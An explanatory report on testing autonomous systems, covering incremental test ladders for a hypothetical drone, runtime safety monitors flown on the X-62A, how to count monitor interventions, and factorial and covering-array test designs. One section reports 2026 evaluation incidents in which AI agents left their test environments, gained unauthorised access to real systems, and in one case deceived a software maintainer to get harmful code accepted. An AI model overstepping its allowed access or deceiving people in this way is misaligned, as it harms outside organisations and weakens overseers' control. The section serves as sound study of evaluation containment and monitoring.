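In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that dozens of agents began in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best ones moved on to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations, and at least five reached the last stage, about six live flights in the X-62A against simulated missiles. The crew took over when an agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

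Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that these flights included more than 100 test points, and that engineers could recreate in simulation what the agents had done in the air, then correct and retest them within hours. This is the repair step of the Department of Defense's cycle, except that the engineers were repairing the agent as well as checking the model. The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight. They judged this mainly by whether the agents flew as expected, rather than by how many missiles they avoided, since some were impossible to evade.

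A partly simulated test leaves out how the simulated part would affect the real sensors. If the drone's team inserts an imaginary pipe into the laser readings, it can check whether the planner steers around the pipe in a real gust, but not whether the laser would have detected a real one.

### When a learned policy changes abruptly

A learned policy can do well in two tested conditions and badly in one that lies between them. Suppose the hypothetical drone flies safely with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon and again with it at 10 degrees. But between 13 and 15 degrees, a wet tank reflects light in a way that never occurred in training, and the drone flies towards the tank. A team that goes from 20 to 10 degrees in one step will see two successes and conclude that it can test with the sun even lower.

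A pilot would normally turn left by banking left and pulling back on the stick. Flight test engineer James Wang told Aerospace America that on one Have Remy flight, an agent instead banked right and pushed forward, which also turned the aircraft left but lifted the crew out of their seats. Few manoeuvres between these two would be useful, so a policy that has learned both might switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the missile's approach, though Wang's account doesn't establish that this happened.

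One response to this problem is to test more densely. If the drone's team tests every 2 degrees, a test will fall in the bad band, whereas testing every 10 degrees from a random starting point has only a one-in-five chance of hitting it. With one factor, the smaller step requires five times as many tests, and the number rises steeply as factors are added. Six factors at ten levels each give a million combinations, and doubling the number of levels gives 64 million.

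Random sampling avoids some of this growth. If the drone fails in 0.1% of the conditions it could meet, 3,000 randomly chosen runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure, however many factors there are. The Department of Defense recommends automatic domain randomisation, in which software varies the surroundings, such as light and terrain, as well as the system's sensor noise and motor limits. People still set the ranges, so the tests never include conditions outside them. Random sampling also needs many runs to find very rare failures. If the drone failed in one condition in a million, the team would need about three million runs for the same 95% chance.

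Boundary search concentrates runs where behaviour changes. Suppose the drone passes a test in a wind of 4 metres per second and fails at 8. The team tests 6, then 5 or 7, and keeps halving the interval. Six runs after the first two, it has located the change to within about 0.06 metres per second, provided that repeated runs give the same result. But the method needs two different results to start. In the low-sun example the drone passes at both ends of the range, so the team can't start a search based only on pass or fail. Measuring how far the drone stays from the nearest pipe makes the search more likely to find the failure, because the distance may start to shrink before the drone crashes.

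Adversarial search uses the results so far to look for a failure. A program could take the ten simulated flights that came closest to a pipe, alter each slightly, run them again and repeat. EVITA, the program that looks for collisions between autonomous cars, works in a similar way, though it favours scenarios with more interactions. Adversarial search can find failures far sooner than random runs if near misses surround them. If the drone flies normally right up to the edge of the bad band, there are no near misses to guide the search, and it does little better than chance. The Department of Defense also uses "adversarial testing" to mean simulated enemy attacks, whose results depend on how well the testers guess what the enemy will do.

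All three methods usually need thousands of runs, most of which take place in simulation. No search will find the low-sun failure in a simulator that doesn't model reflections from wet tanks. Searching is still worthwhile because each failure it finds gives the team a specific condition to check in a higher-fidelity test. But a search that finds nothing doesn't show that behaviour is smooth between the tested points. In live tests, the team should therefore assume that the next small step could bring completely different behaviour, and make sure that people and equipment would survive it. The X-62A's safety pilot provided this protection.

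### A six-step ladder for the drone

The invented drone's team could order its tests as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Test | What is new | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed 500 sensor recordings to the position software, then test the planner in the same way | Realistic sensor errors | A wrong output in a log |
| 2 | Run 20,000 simulated missions in which the complete software chooses its own route | Connected software; closed-loop testing | A simulated crash |
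| 3 | Repeat 300 of those missions on the drone's own computer, with the motors disconnected | Real processing delays | A damaged computer |
| 4 | Fly 30 missions over an empty field, with simulated obstacles | Real motion, wind and battery | A wrecked drone |
| 5 | Repeat those 30 missions with foam obstacles in the same places | Real detection of obstacles | A wrecked drone |
| 6 | Fly at the industrial site while work has stopped | Steel, dust and real equipment | A damaged pipe or tank |

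Steps 3 and 5 repeat earlier missions so that the team can compare results. If a mission succeeds in step 2 and fails in step 3, the drone's own computer is the first thing to examine. Step 2 is a larger change because it both connects the programs and moves from open-loop to closed-loop testing. The team can split this change up by starting with stubs and replacing them one at a time.

Step 4 is the first in which the drone could hurt someone, so the team reduces the drone's autonomy. For the first ten missions, the drone visits its points in a fixed order. After that, it chooses the order itself. A person with a remote control watches every flight.

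Suppose the drone has no collisions in the 30 flights of step 4 and four in the 30 flights of step 5. These counts suggest that real detection is the cause, but they don't prove it. If the two steps were equally dangerous, four collisions spread randomly over the 60 flights would all fall in step 5 about 6% of the time. The log is stronger evidence because it shows that the laser missed a thin pipe before every collision.

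The team first changes the simulated laser so that it misses thin pipes as often as the real one does, then reruns the 20,000 missions of step 2. Missions that looked easy now end in collisions, and the team uses these results to estimate how common the problem is. It then changes the planner to keep farther away from places where the camera detects a pipe and the laser doesn't. Because the planner has changed, the team works up again from step 1, but it can begin with the missions that the change is most likely to affect.

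At the industrial site, the drone first inspects three points in a fixed order on a calm day. Next, it chooses among the six possible orders for those three points. Later, the team gives it all twelve points. Before each increase, the team writes down what results would justify it.

Weather could still spoil the comparison between steps 4 and 5. If the team flew all the simulated-obstacle flights in a calm week and all the foam-obstacle flights in a windy one, either the wind or the laser could explain the collisions. Once the drone has completed step 4 safely, the team can repeat some of that step's missions on the same days as step 5, choosing at random whether each flight has simulated or foam obstacles.

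## Limiting harm while the system acts freely

A test pilot's plan lists every manoeuvre, so the team can ask what would happen if each one went wrong and remove any that could do too much damage. The plan limits the harm as long as the pilot follows it. The hypothetical drone chooses its own route from too many possibilities for its team to review one by one, so the team has to set limits that apply to every route.

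A team can limit the system's actions or their effects. Capping the drone's speed at 2 metres per second instead of 4 limits its actions, and cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Sending every worker home before the flight limits the effects, because the drone can't injure a worker whatever it does. A limit on actions only helps if the team knows which actions are dangerous, while a limit on effects also covers unexpected behaviour. But limits on effects often make a test less realistic. An empty site, for example, has no moving workers for the drone to avoid.

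### Fences, altitude limits and people

A geofence is a virtual boundary that software compares with the system's position. It has to take effect well before the real boundary. At 4 metres per second, the drone covers 4.4 metres before it stops, 2.4 of them during its software delay. If its position may also be a metre off, the fence must trigger at least 5.4 metres inside the real boundary. (All the drone's figures in this section are invented.)

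The fence also needs its own source of position. If it uses the same estimate as the planner, low sun will cause errors in both at once. A separate satellite receiver avoids this problem, but steel could still block its signal. The team therefore needs a rule for when the position is lost, such as landing immediately.

An altitude ceiling limits how far a falling drone can travel, which helps determine how much ground the team has to clear. If the motors stop at 30 metres while the drone is flying at 4 metres per second, it lands about 10 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. From 10 metres up, it lands about 6 metres further on.

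A person with a remote control can deal with dangers that nobody programmed a limit for, but only if the dangers develop slowly. Suppose she takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button. The drone travels 6 metres in that time and 2 more while stopping. She can stop a drone drifting towards a road in time, but not one that turns suddenly in a 2-metre gap between pipes. The team should also test the override, including what the drone does when it loses radio contact.

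Abort criteria are rules, written before the test, for when to stop. The drone's team might use these:

| Observation | What the team stops |
|---|---|
| Position uncertainty stays above 1 metre for 2 seconds | The flight |
| Charge falls below 30% before the drone has turned for home | The flight |
| The drone crosses the geofence | All flights that day |
| The drone makes a manoeuvre that the log doesn't explain | All flights until someone finds the cause |

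The team can make all four observations before any damage occurs. It writes the rules early because people halfway through an expensive day of flying have a reason to dismiss an odd manoeuvre as harmless.

### Switching control and blending it

Runtime assurance, the separate monitor described earlier for the Have Leash aircraft, can react much faster than a person. Many such monitors work by switching. They do nothing until the system reaches a limit, then take away all of its control. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

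The X-62A also has older safety trips that switch control. When the aircraft exceeds a limit, such as the maximum load on the airframe, they automatically disconnect the experimental software and return control to the safety pilot. This method is simple and easy to check, but each trip ends the test, and frequent trips make it hard to study flight close to a limit.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents an alternative called Guardrails, which takes control gradually. It repeats four steps throughout the flight:

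1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now. On the X-62A, the manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.
2. It finds the smallest margin between the aircraft and any limit during that predicted turn. It also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn within a set time.
3. It converts the margin into a blending parameter, λ, between 0 and 1. With a large margin, λ is close to 0. With no margin left, it is 1.
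4. It mixes the two commands. At 0, the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and at 1, the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

The formulas for the last two steps are short. If *m* is the margin (counted as zero if it is negative) and β is a number that sets how sharply the monitor reacts, then:

λ = e^(−β*m*)

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Suppose the drone had a monitor of this kind, with braking as its backup manoeuvre and β set to 0.5 per metre. The drone is 12 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 4 metres per second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so its margin is 10 metres, λ is less than 0.01, and the planner has almost full control. The planner's control decreases as the drone approaches the fence. At 4 metres from the fence, the margin is 2 metres and λ is about 0.37. If the planner still commands 4 metres per second and the backup commands zero,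 the drone receives a command to fly at about 2.5 metres per second.

The prediction in the first step addresses a weakness of some earlier designs. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a monitor that changes a flight controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe. (A control barrier function is a formula whose value stays at or above zero while a system is safe.) Their safety proof sets no limit on how large a command can be. They note that simply capping the commands at realistic values loses the guarantee, and they instead tuned the monitor to keep its commands reasonable in simulation. Guardrails starts from a turn that the aircraft can fly, so the margin already reflects how tightly it can turn.

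Blending also has a weakness, because the mixture can be a command that neither source would give. If the drone's planner steers left around a tank and the backup steers right, an equal mixture sends the drone straight at the tank. The backup takes over as the margin shrinks, but by then the drone is closer to the tank than either command alone would have brought it.

### The Guardrails flights

The 14 test points took five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, supplied the commands in every test.

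The engineers began by testing one limit at a time. In the first test they describe, the monitor had to keep the load between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. (One g is the load in level flight.) Guardrails tried to do this by capping the load command, without needing a predicted turn. The measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response to a command is more complicated than the monitor's model of it.

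For the altitude test, the engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly past each, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. Near the limits, however, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as λ rose and fell and control passed back and forth. A stronger reaction from the monitor would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. Guardrails also began to act fairly far above the floor, which ruled out some flying that was probably safe.

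In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The monitor banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, while λ stayed near 1 and the aircraft held its course.

The engineers then combined limits. In one test, the pilot flew at the geofence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the boundary and the altitude floor at about the same time. The monitor banked the aircraft and pulled it up, and the pilot later ended the test by taking over. The last tests added the load limit. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes. The geofence and altitude limits held, but the load again slightly exceeded its limit. Testing limits together matters because avoiding one can bring the aircraft closer to another. For example, pulling up hard to stay above the altitude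 floor increases the load.

These flights are good evidence that the monitor works on a real jet against someone deliberately trying to defeat it. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point flying in still air. The small load violations show that the real aircraft differs from this model.

The flights are weaker evidence of how Guardrails would work with a learned policy. A pilot can feel the monitor push back and knows why. A policy trained without the monitor might respond to the unexpected motion with ever stronger commands, or change its commands many times a second. A team could test for both problems in simulation before letting an agent fly with the monitor.

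### What an interrupted run reveals

A monitor makes a test safer but removes some of the evidence. If the monitor stops the drone 2 metres from a pipe, nobody knows whether the planner would have turned the drone away a moment later.

Suppose the drone makes 50 flights with a monitor that stops it near obstacles. It completes 40 missions without help, the monitor stops eight, and two end in a collision because the monitor acts too late. The team could count the eight interventions in three ways:

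| Interventions count as | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 48 of 50 (96%) | How often the drone and monitor together avoid a collision |
| Failures | 40 of 50 (80%) | How often the drone finishes its mission without help |
| A separate outcome | 40 completed, 8 stopped, 2 collisions | Both of these, with the uncertain cases still visible |

Counting interventions as passes is reasonable if the question is about safety and the drone will always carry the same monitor. But it doesn't measure whether the drone does its job, since a stopped drone hasn't photographed its remaining points. Counting interventions as failures measures fairly well how often the drone finishes on its own, but exaggerates the danger if the monitor often intervenes unnecessarily.

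Neither count gives the planner's own collision rate. The planner would have had two collisions in 50 flights (4%) if all eight stopped flights would have ended safely, and ten (20%) if all eight would have ended in collisions. The team can calculate this range only if it counts stopped flights and collisions separately. It also shouldn't discard the stopped flights, because the monitor stops the ones that look most dangerous, and the remaining flights would make the planner look safer than it is.

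The two simpler counts can also change when the planner hasn't. Suppose the team makes the monitor more cautious, and it stops 15 of the next 50 flights, with no collisions. The success rate rises from 96% to 100% if interventions count as passes, and falls from 80% to 70% if they count as failures. The team therefore has to keep the monitor's settings the same when comparing two versions of the planner.

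Blending makes interventions harder to count because it may not be clear when one occurs. With the formula above, λ is never exactly zero, so the monitor changes every command at least slightly. The team needs to log what the planner requested, what the monitor sent on and the value of λ. It could then count an intervention whenever λ exceeds a threshold set before the flights, such as 0.1.

The team can recover some of the missing evidence in simulation by recreating the moment before each intervention, switching off the simulated monitor and letting the planner continue 100 times with slightly different wind and sensor noise. If the simulated drone hits the pipe in 90 of those runs, the monitor probably prevented a collision, but if it hits the pipe in only three, the monitor probably acted too early. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, so the team can check a few cases in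 the air with foam obstacles and a monitor that waits longer.

### When the limits on AI agents failed

Permissions limit which files, accounts and programs a language-model agent can use, and network isolation limits which other computers it can reach. An isolated agent can try any command, but the effects stay on the test machines. Telling the agent in its instructions that it has no internet access does not isolate it, because the statement can be wrong and the agent can ignore it.

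In 2026, tests of agents' hacking skills showed what can happen when such limits are missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which the company's Claude AI models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, although Anthropic assumed it did not and told the models so.

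Anthropic began checking its past tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In the most serious, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

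The rate of six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure how often the models would misuse an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had one. The false statement about internet access may also have contributed. Given what they had been told, the models reasonably assumed at first that the real systems were part of the exercise. They responded differently to later evidence. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

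Before the tests, someone could have exposed the mistake simply by trying to reach the internet from the test machine. The same mistake can affect several developers at once if they share a supplier. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet through a misconfigured Irregular environment.

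The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. AISI did not expect the agents to use the connection against real people. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

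AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

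These figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. Open internet access had removed both the separation between runs and the barrier to the outside world. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, though others overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

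The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and stopped every run within an hour. The delay occurred because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents and no automatic rule for stopping them.

Clearer instructions might have helped in both cases. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. But a later experiment gives a reason not to rely on instructions. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI edited the model's summary of its progress to say that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. The edit described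 the target but didn't forbid attacking it, so the result doesn't show that a clear ban would fail, but a network block doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

Both organisations have since added limits that operate during the test. AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any such action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

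Anthropic's monitor enforces an abort criterion in software and, like the drone's monitor, prevents testers from gathering some evidence. The research model that stopped on its own had already broken into a real company's system. If the new monitor had been running, it would probably have ended the task before the break-in. That would have protected the company, but Anthropic wouldn't have learned that the model could recognise its mistake and stop. To study that behaviour safely, testers can let the agent continue on an isolated copy of the internet services it was trying to reach.

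## Varying one condition at a time or several together

Once a team has limited the possible harm, it can vary the test conditions to see which changes make the system fail. In one-factor-at-a-time testing, the team tests the system under baseline conditions, then changes one factor at a time, returning each to its baseline value before changing the next. This isolates the effect of each factor when the others are at baseline, but it can't reveal problems that occur only when two or more factors change together.

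### A failure that needs two conditions

Suppose the drone's team is worried about low sun and degraded satellite positioning, which is common near steel. It simulates 100 missions under each of four combinations: neither condition, low sun only, degraded positioning only, and both. The failure rates below are invented.

| | Normal satellite positioning | Degraded satellite positioning |
|---|---|---|
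| Overcast | 1% | 2% |
| Low sun | 2% | 30% |

A team that changed one factor at a time would test only three of these four cells. It would conclude that each condition adds one percentage point to the failure rate, an increase that hardly seems worth fixing.

The jump to 30% comes from how the drone's software estimates position. When satellite fixes are poor, the software relies on visible landmarks, and when low sun hides the landmarks, it relies on satellite fixes. If it loses both, it has only the motion sensors, whose errors accumulate. The team's map of the drone shows both signals feeding the same position estimate, which would be a reason to test the two conditions together. Conditions that disable a component and its backup are always worth combining.

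To measure the interaction, the team first needs a prediction of how often the drone would fail if the two conditions did not interact. It can calculate one from the odds, which are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The baseline odds are 1/99, or about 0.0101. In low sun they are 2/98, or about 0.0204, so low sun has an odds ratio of about 2.02, meaning that it multiplies the odds of failure by that much. Degraded positioning has the same odds ratio. If each condition had the same effect whether or not the other was present, the odds with both would be:

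0.0101 × 2.02 × 2.02 ≈ 0.041

That corresponds to a failure rate of about 4%. The observed odds are 30/70, or about 0.43, which is about 10 times the predicted odds. This multiple is the interaction odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no interaction.

Whether two conditions interact can depend on the scale. Adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds predicts a combined rate of 3%, so an observed rate of 4% would be a small interaction on the percentage-point scale and almost none on the odds scale. The team should therefore report all four rates along with any summary.

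The interaction odds ratio of 10 is also very uncertain, because it depends on only five failures in the three safer cells. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 175, so these 400 runs don't firmly establish an interaction on the odds scale. They do show that the combination is dangerous, since its 30% failure rate is 27 percentage points above the additive prediction, with an interval of about 17 to 37 points. If the team ran 1,000 missions per cell and saw the same rates, the interval for the odds ratio would narrow to about 4 to 25.

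### Why factorial designs need fewer runs

The four-cell test is a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors' levels. With *k* two-level factors, it has 2^*k* combinations. Every run provides information about every factor, so the design is more efficient than it looks.

Suppose the team adds strong wind as a third factor, flies one simulated mission under each of the eight combinations, and measures how close the drone comes to a pipe. To estimate the main effect of low sun, which is its average effect across the levels of the other factors, the team compares the four low-sun runs with the four overcast ones. It then regroups the same eight runs to estimate the effects of degraded positioning and wind. A team that changes one factor at a time can't regroup its runs this way, so to compare four runs with four for each factor, it needs four at baseline and four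 under each of the three changes, or 16 in all. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, makes the same comparison of 16 runs with eight.

The general formula follows from the size of the random error. If the results of single runs have variance σ², the difference between two averages of *n* runs has variance 2σ²/*n*. A factorial design with *N* runs compares *N*/2 with *N*/2 for every factor. To match this precision, a one-factor-at-a-time team needs *N*/2 runs at baseline and *N*/2 under each of *k* changes:

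(*k* + 1) × *N*/2 runs, or (*k* + 1)/2 times as many

With ten factors, that is 5.5 times as many runs. The team could reduce this to about 4.3 times at best by repeating the baseline more often than the other conditions.

The formula assumes that random error is equally large under all conditions. This is only roughly true of failure rates, since a rate near 30% varies more from sample to sample than one near 1%.

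The two methods also estimate the same quantity only if the factors don't interact. In the drone's four cells, the main effect of low sun is 14.5 percentage points, the average of 2% and 30% minus the average of 1% and 2%. One-factor-at-a-time testing gives one point, which is the effect of low sun when satellite positioning is normal. When positioning is degraded, low sun adds 28 points, so the main effect describes neither situation. When an interaction is this strong, the team should report the effect of low sun separately for each level of satellite positioning.

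### Fractional designs and aliasing

Each additional two-level factor doubles the size of a full factorial design. A fractional factorial design needs fewer runs because it tests only a selected subset of the combinations, but it introduces aliasing, in which two effects would produce the same pattern in the results, so the team can't separate them.

The table below shows four of the eight combinations of sun, satellite positioning and wind. Suppose wind has no effect on the drone, so the failure rates are the same as before.

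| Low sun | Degraded positioning | Strong wind | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 1% |
| Yes | No | No | 2% |
| No | Yes | No | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% |

The average failure rate is 15.5% in strong wind and 2% in light wind, but the whole 13.5-point difference comes from the interaction between sun and positioning. In this design, the wind is strong exactly when the other two factors are both normal or both adverse, so the effect of wind is aliased with their interaction.

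The team can separate the effect of wind from the interaction by running the other four combinations, in which the wind is reversed. In these runs, strong wind appears to reduce the failure rate by 13.5 points. Averaging the two halves gives an effect of zero for wind and leaves the interaction visible. The team has now run the full factorial design, so it has saved no runs, but it could have stopped after the first half if the results had shown no large effects.

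A design's resolution indicates how serious its aliasing is. At resolution III, as in the table, main effects can be aliases of two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects can be aliases only of interactions among three or more factors, but two-factor interactions can still be aliases of each other. At resolution V, the team can also tell two-factor interactions apart, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

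A fractional design works well if the team has good reason to think that the interactions it can't separate are small. For the drone, the team already suspects sun and positioning, so it should choose a design that doesn't alias their interaction with any main effect.

### Six tests that cover every pair

Suppose the team has ten factors with two levels each. A full factorial design has 1,024 combinations, and one-factor-at-a-time testing has 11 conditions, the baseline and one change for each factor. If the team only needs every pair of levels from different factors to appear together at least once, six tests are enough.

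These six tests form a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any chosen number of factors, here two. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, explain how to construct one. In test 1, every factor is at its baseline level. Each factor then takes its adverse level in three of the remaining five tests, and no two factors use the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, one for each factor:

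| Adverse condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Degraded positioning | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Strong wind | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Dust | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Narrow gaps | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Moved equipment | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Moving workers | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
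| Cold battery | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Weak radio link | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier camera | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two of these conditions are both absent in test 1. They occur together at least once, because two sets of three tests can't fit into five without overlapping. Each condition also occurs at least once without the other, because the two sets differ.

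The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of levels, and the six tests cover all 180 combinations. The 11 one-at-a-time conditions cover 135 and miss the 45 in which two adverse conditions occur together. According to Lawrence and colleagues, 12 tests can cover every combination of levels for any three factors, and 24 can do so for any four. The team could therefore cover all the three-factor combinations with only one more test than one-at-a-time testing requires.

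Covering arrays grow slowly as the number of factors increases. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with 34 two-level factors, which have about 17 billion combinations. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every combination of levels for any three factors. The number of tests grows faster as levels are added. If each factor has ten levels, a single pair of factors has 100 combinations, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests.

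Covering a combination doesn't guarantee detecting the failure it causes. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, bases its definition of detection on failures that occur in every test containing the combination. The drone, however, fails in only 30% of missions with low sun and degraded positioning. These two conditions occur together in tests 2 and 3 of the array above. If the other conditions make no difference, running each test once leaves a 49% chance of seeing no failure from this combination. For a pair that occurs together in only one test, the team would have to run the array nine times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at that rate.

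The team also can't estimate ten separate effects from six results. Even if the drone behaves the same way every time and fails only in test 4, any of the 15 pairs of levels that occur only in that test could have caused the failure. The table below compares what the team can estimate with each design when there are ten factors. The fractional designs are standard, and their estimates assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

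| Design | Conditions | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array for pairs | 6 | No separate effects |
| One factor at a time | 11 | Each factor's effect when the others are at baseline |
| Fractional, resolution III | 16 | Main effects, if no two factors interact |
| Fractional, resolution IV | 32 | Main effects, even if pairs interact |
| Fractional, resolution V | 128 | Main effects and two-factor interactions |
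| Full factorial | 1,024 | All main effects and interactions |

Covering arrays and factorial designs conflict with incremental build-up because they combine many adverse conditions in a single test. Tests 2 to 6 in the array each combine six, and the runs in a full factorial design combine five on average, while one-factor-at-a-time testing never uses more than one. The drone's team should therefore run the array in simulation first. If the simulation reveals a dangerous pair of conditions, the team can fly with each one alone before combining them in the air.

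Some combinations may also be impossible for any system to handle. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical driving tests ignore what the vehicle is physically able to do, and so reject vehicles unfairly. The drone's team could make the same mistake by combining a gap just wider than the drone with a wind that no drone of its size could hold steady in. The team can exclude such combinations before building the array, and NIST's free software for generating arrays accepts rules for doing so.

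### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Testing every pair of conditions is enough only if no failure needs more than two of them. In 1999, NIST began studying how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. For *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions behind each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example with two conditions, a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to zero metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute.

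No failure in the studies needed more than six conditions. The 2010 NIST guide adds results for network security software and for TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the faults. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
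| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs could therefore have missed 3% of the medical-device failures but 47% of the TCAS ones. NIST's "interaction rule" is that one or two factors cause most failures, and combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors when a failure would be serious.

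Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have counted too many. The studies also include only failures that somebody found and described. A failure that needed eight conditions would be rarer and harder to trace, so it would be less likely to appear in a database.

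NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in multiple studies, testing all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. But exhaustive testing is possible only for fairly small systems, and NIST says there is still no guarantee of finding every defect.

### Whether the finding carries over to automated driving

The system closest to an autonomous vehicle in the 2004 paper is the Remote Agent, software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that made its planner produce incorrect plans or fail to find a feasible one, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The researchers didn't investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining bugs. These results suggest that testing pairs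 is useful for a planner, but they don't establish that six conditions are enough to trigger every bug.

The likely reason for NIST's rule also applies poorly to learned policies. The 2010 guide suggests that failures take only a few conditions to trigger because few decision points in a program depend on many variables. Among 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network that steers a car has no comparable decision points, and each of its outputs can depend on thousands of inputs. Its failures might still take only a few conditions to trigger, but the reason would have to be different.

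Covering arrays also require testers to divide continuous quantities into a few levels and to assume that the system behaves the same way throughout each level. Li and colleagues examined two related assumptions in eight openly available autopilots for cars. The first is that an autopilot that passes a harder test will pass easier ones. The second is that an autopilot that can complete a manoeuvre from a given starting point can also complete it from any intermediate point. Most of the autopilots violated these assumptions. If a car merges safely into a 20-metre gap but fails with a 30-metre one, a single test cannot represent all "short gaps".

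In driving, the order and timing of events matter too. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that their approach might work less well for software that runs in real time or depends on sequences of events. Uber's software in the Tempe crash did both. It discarded the woman's past positions whenever it changed her classification, so its predictions depended on when those changes occurred. A test defined only by darkness, speed and the presence of a pedestrian could have missed the problem.

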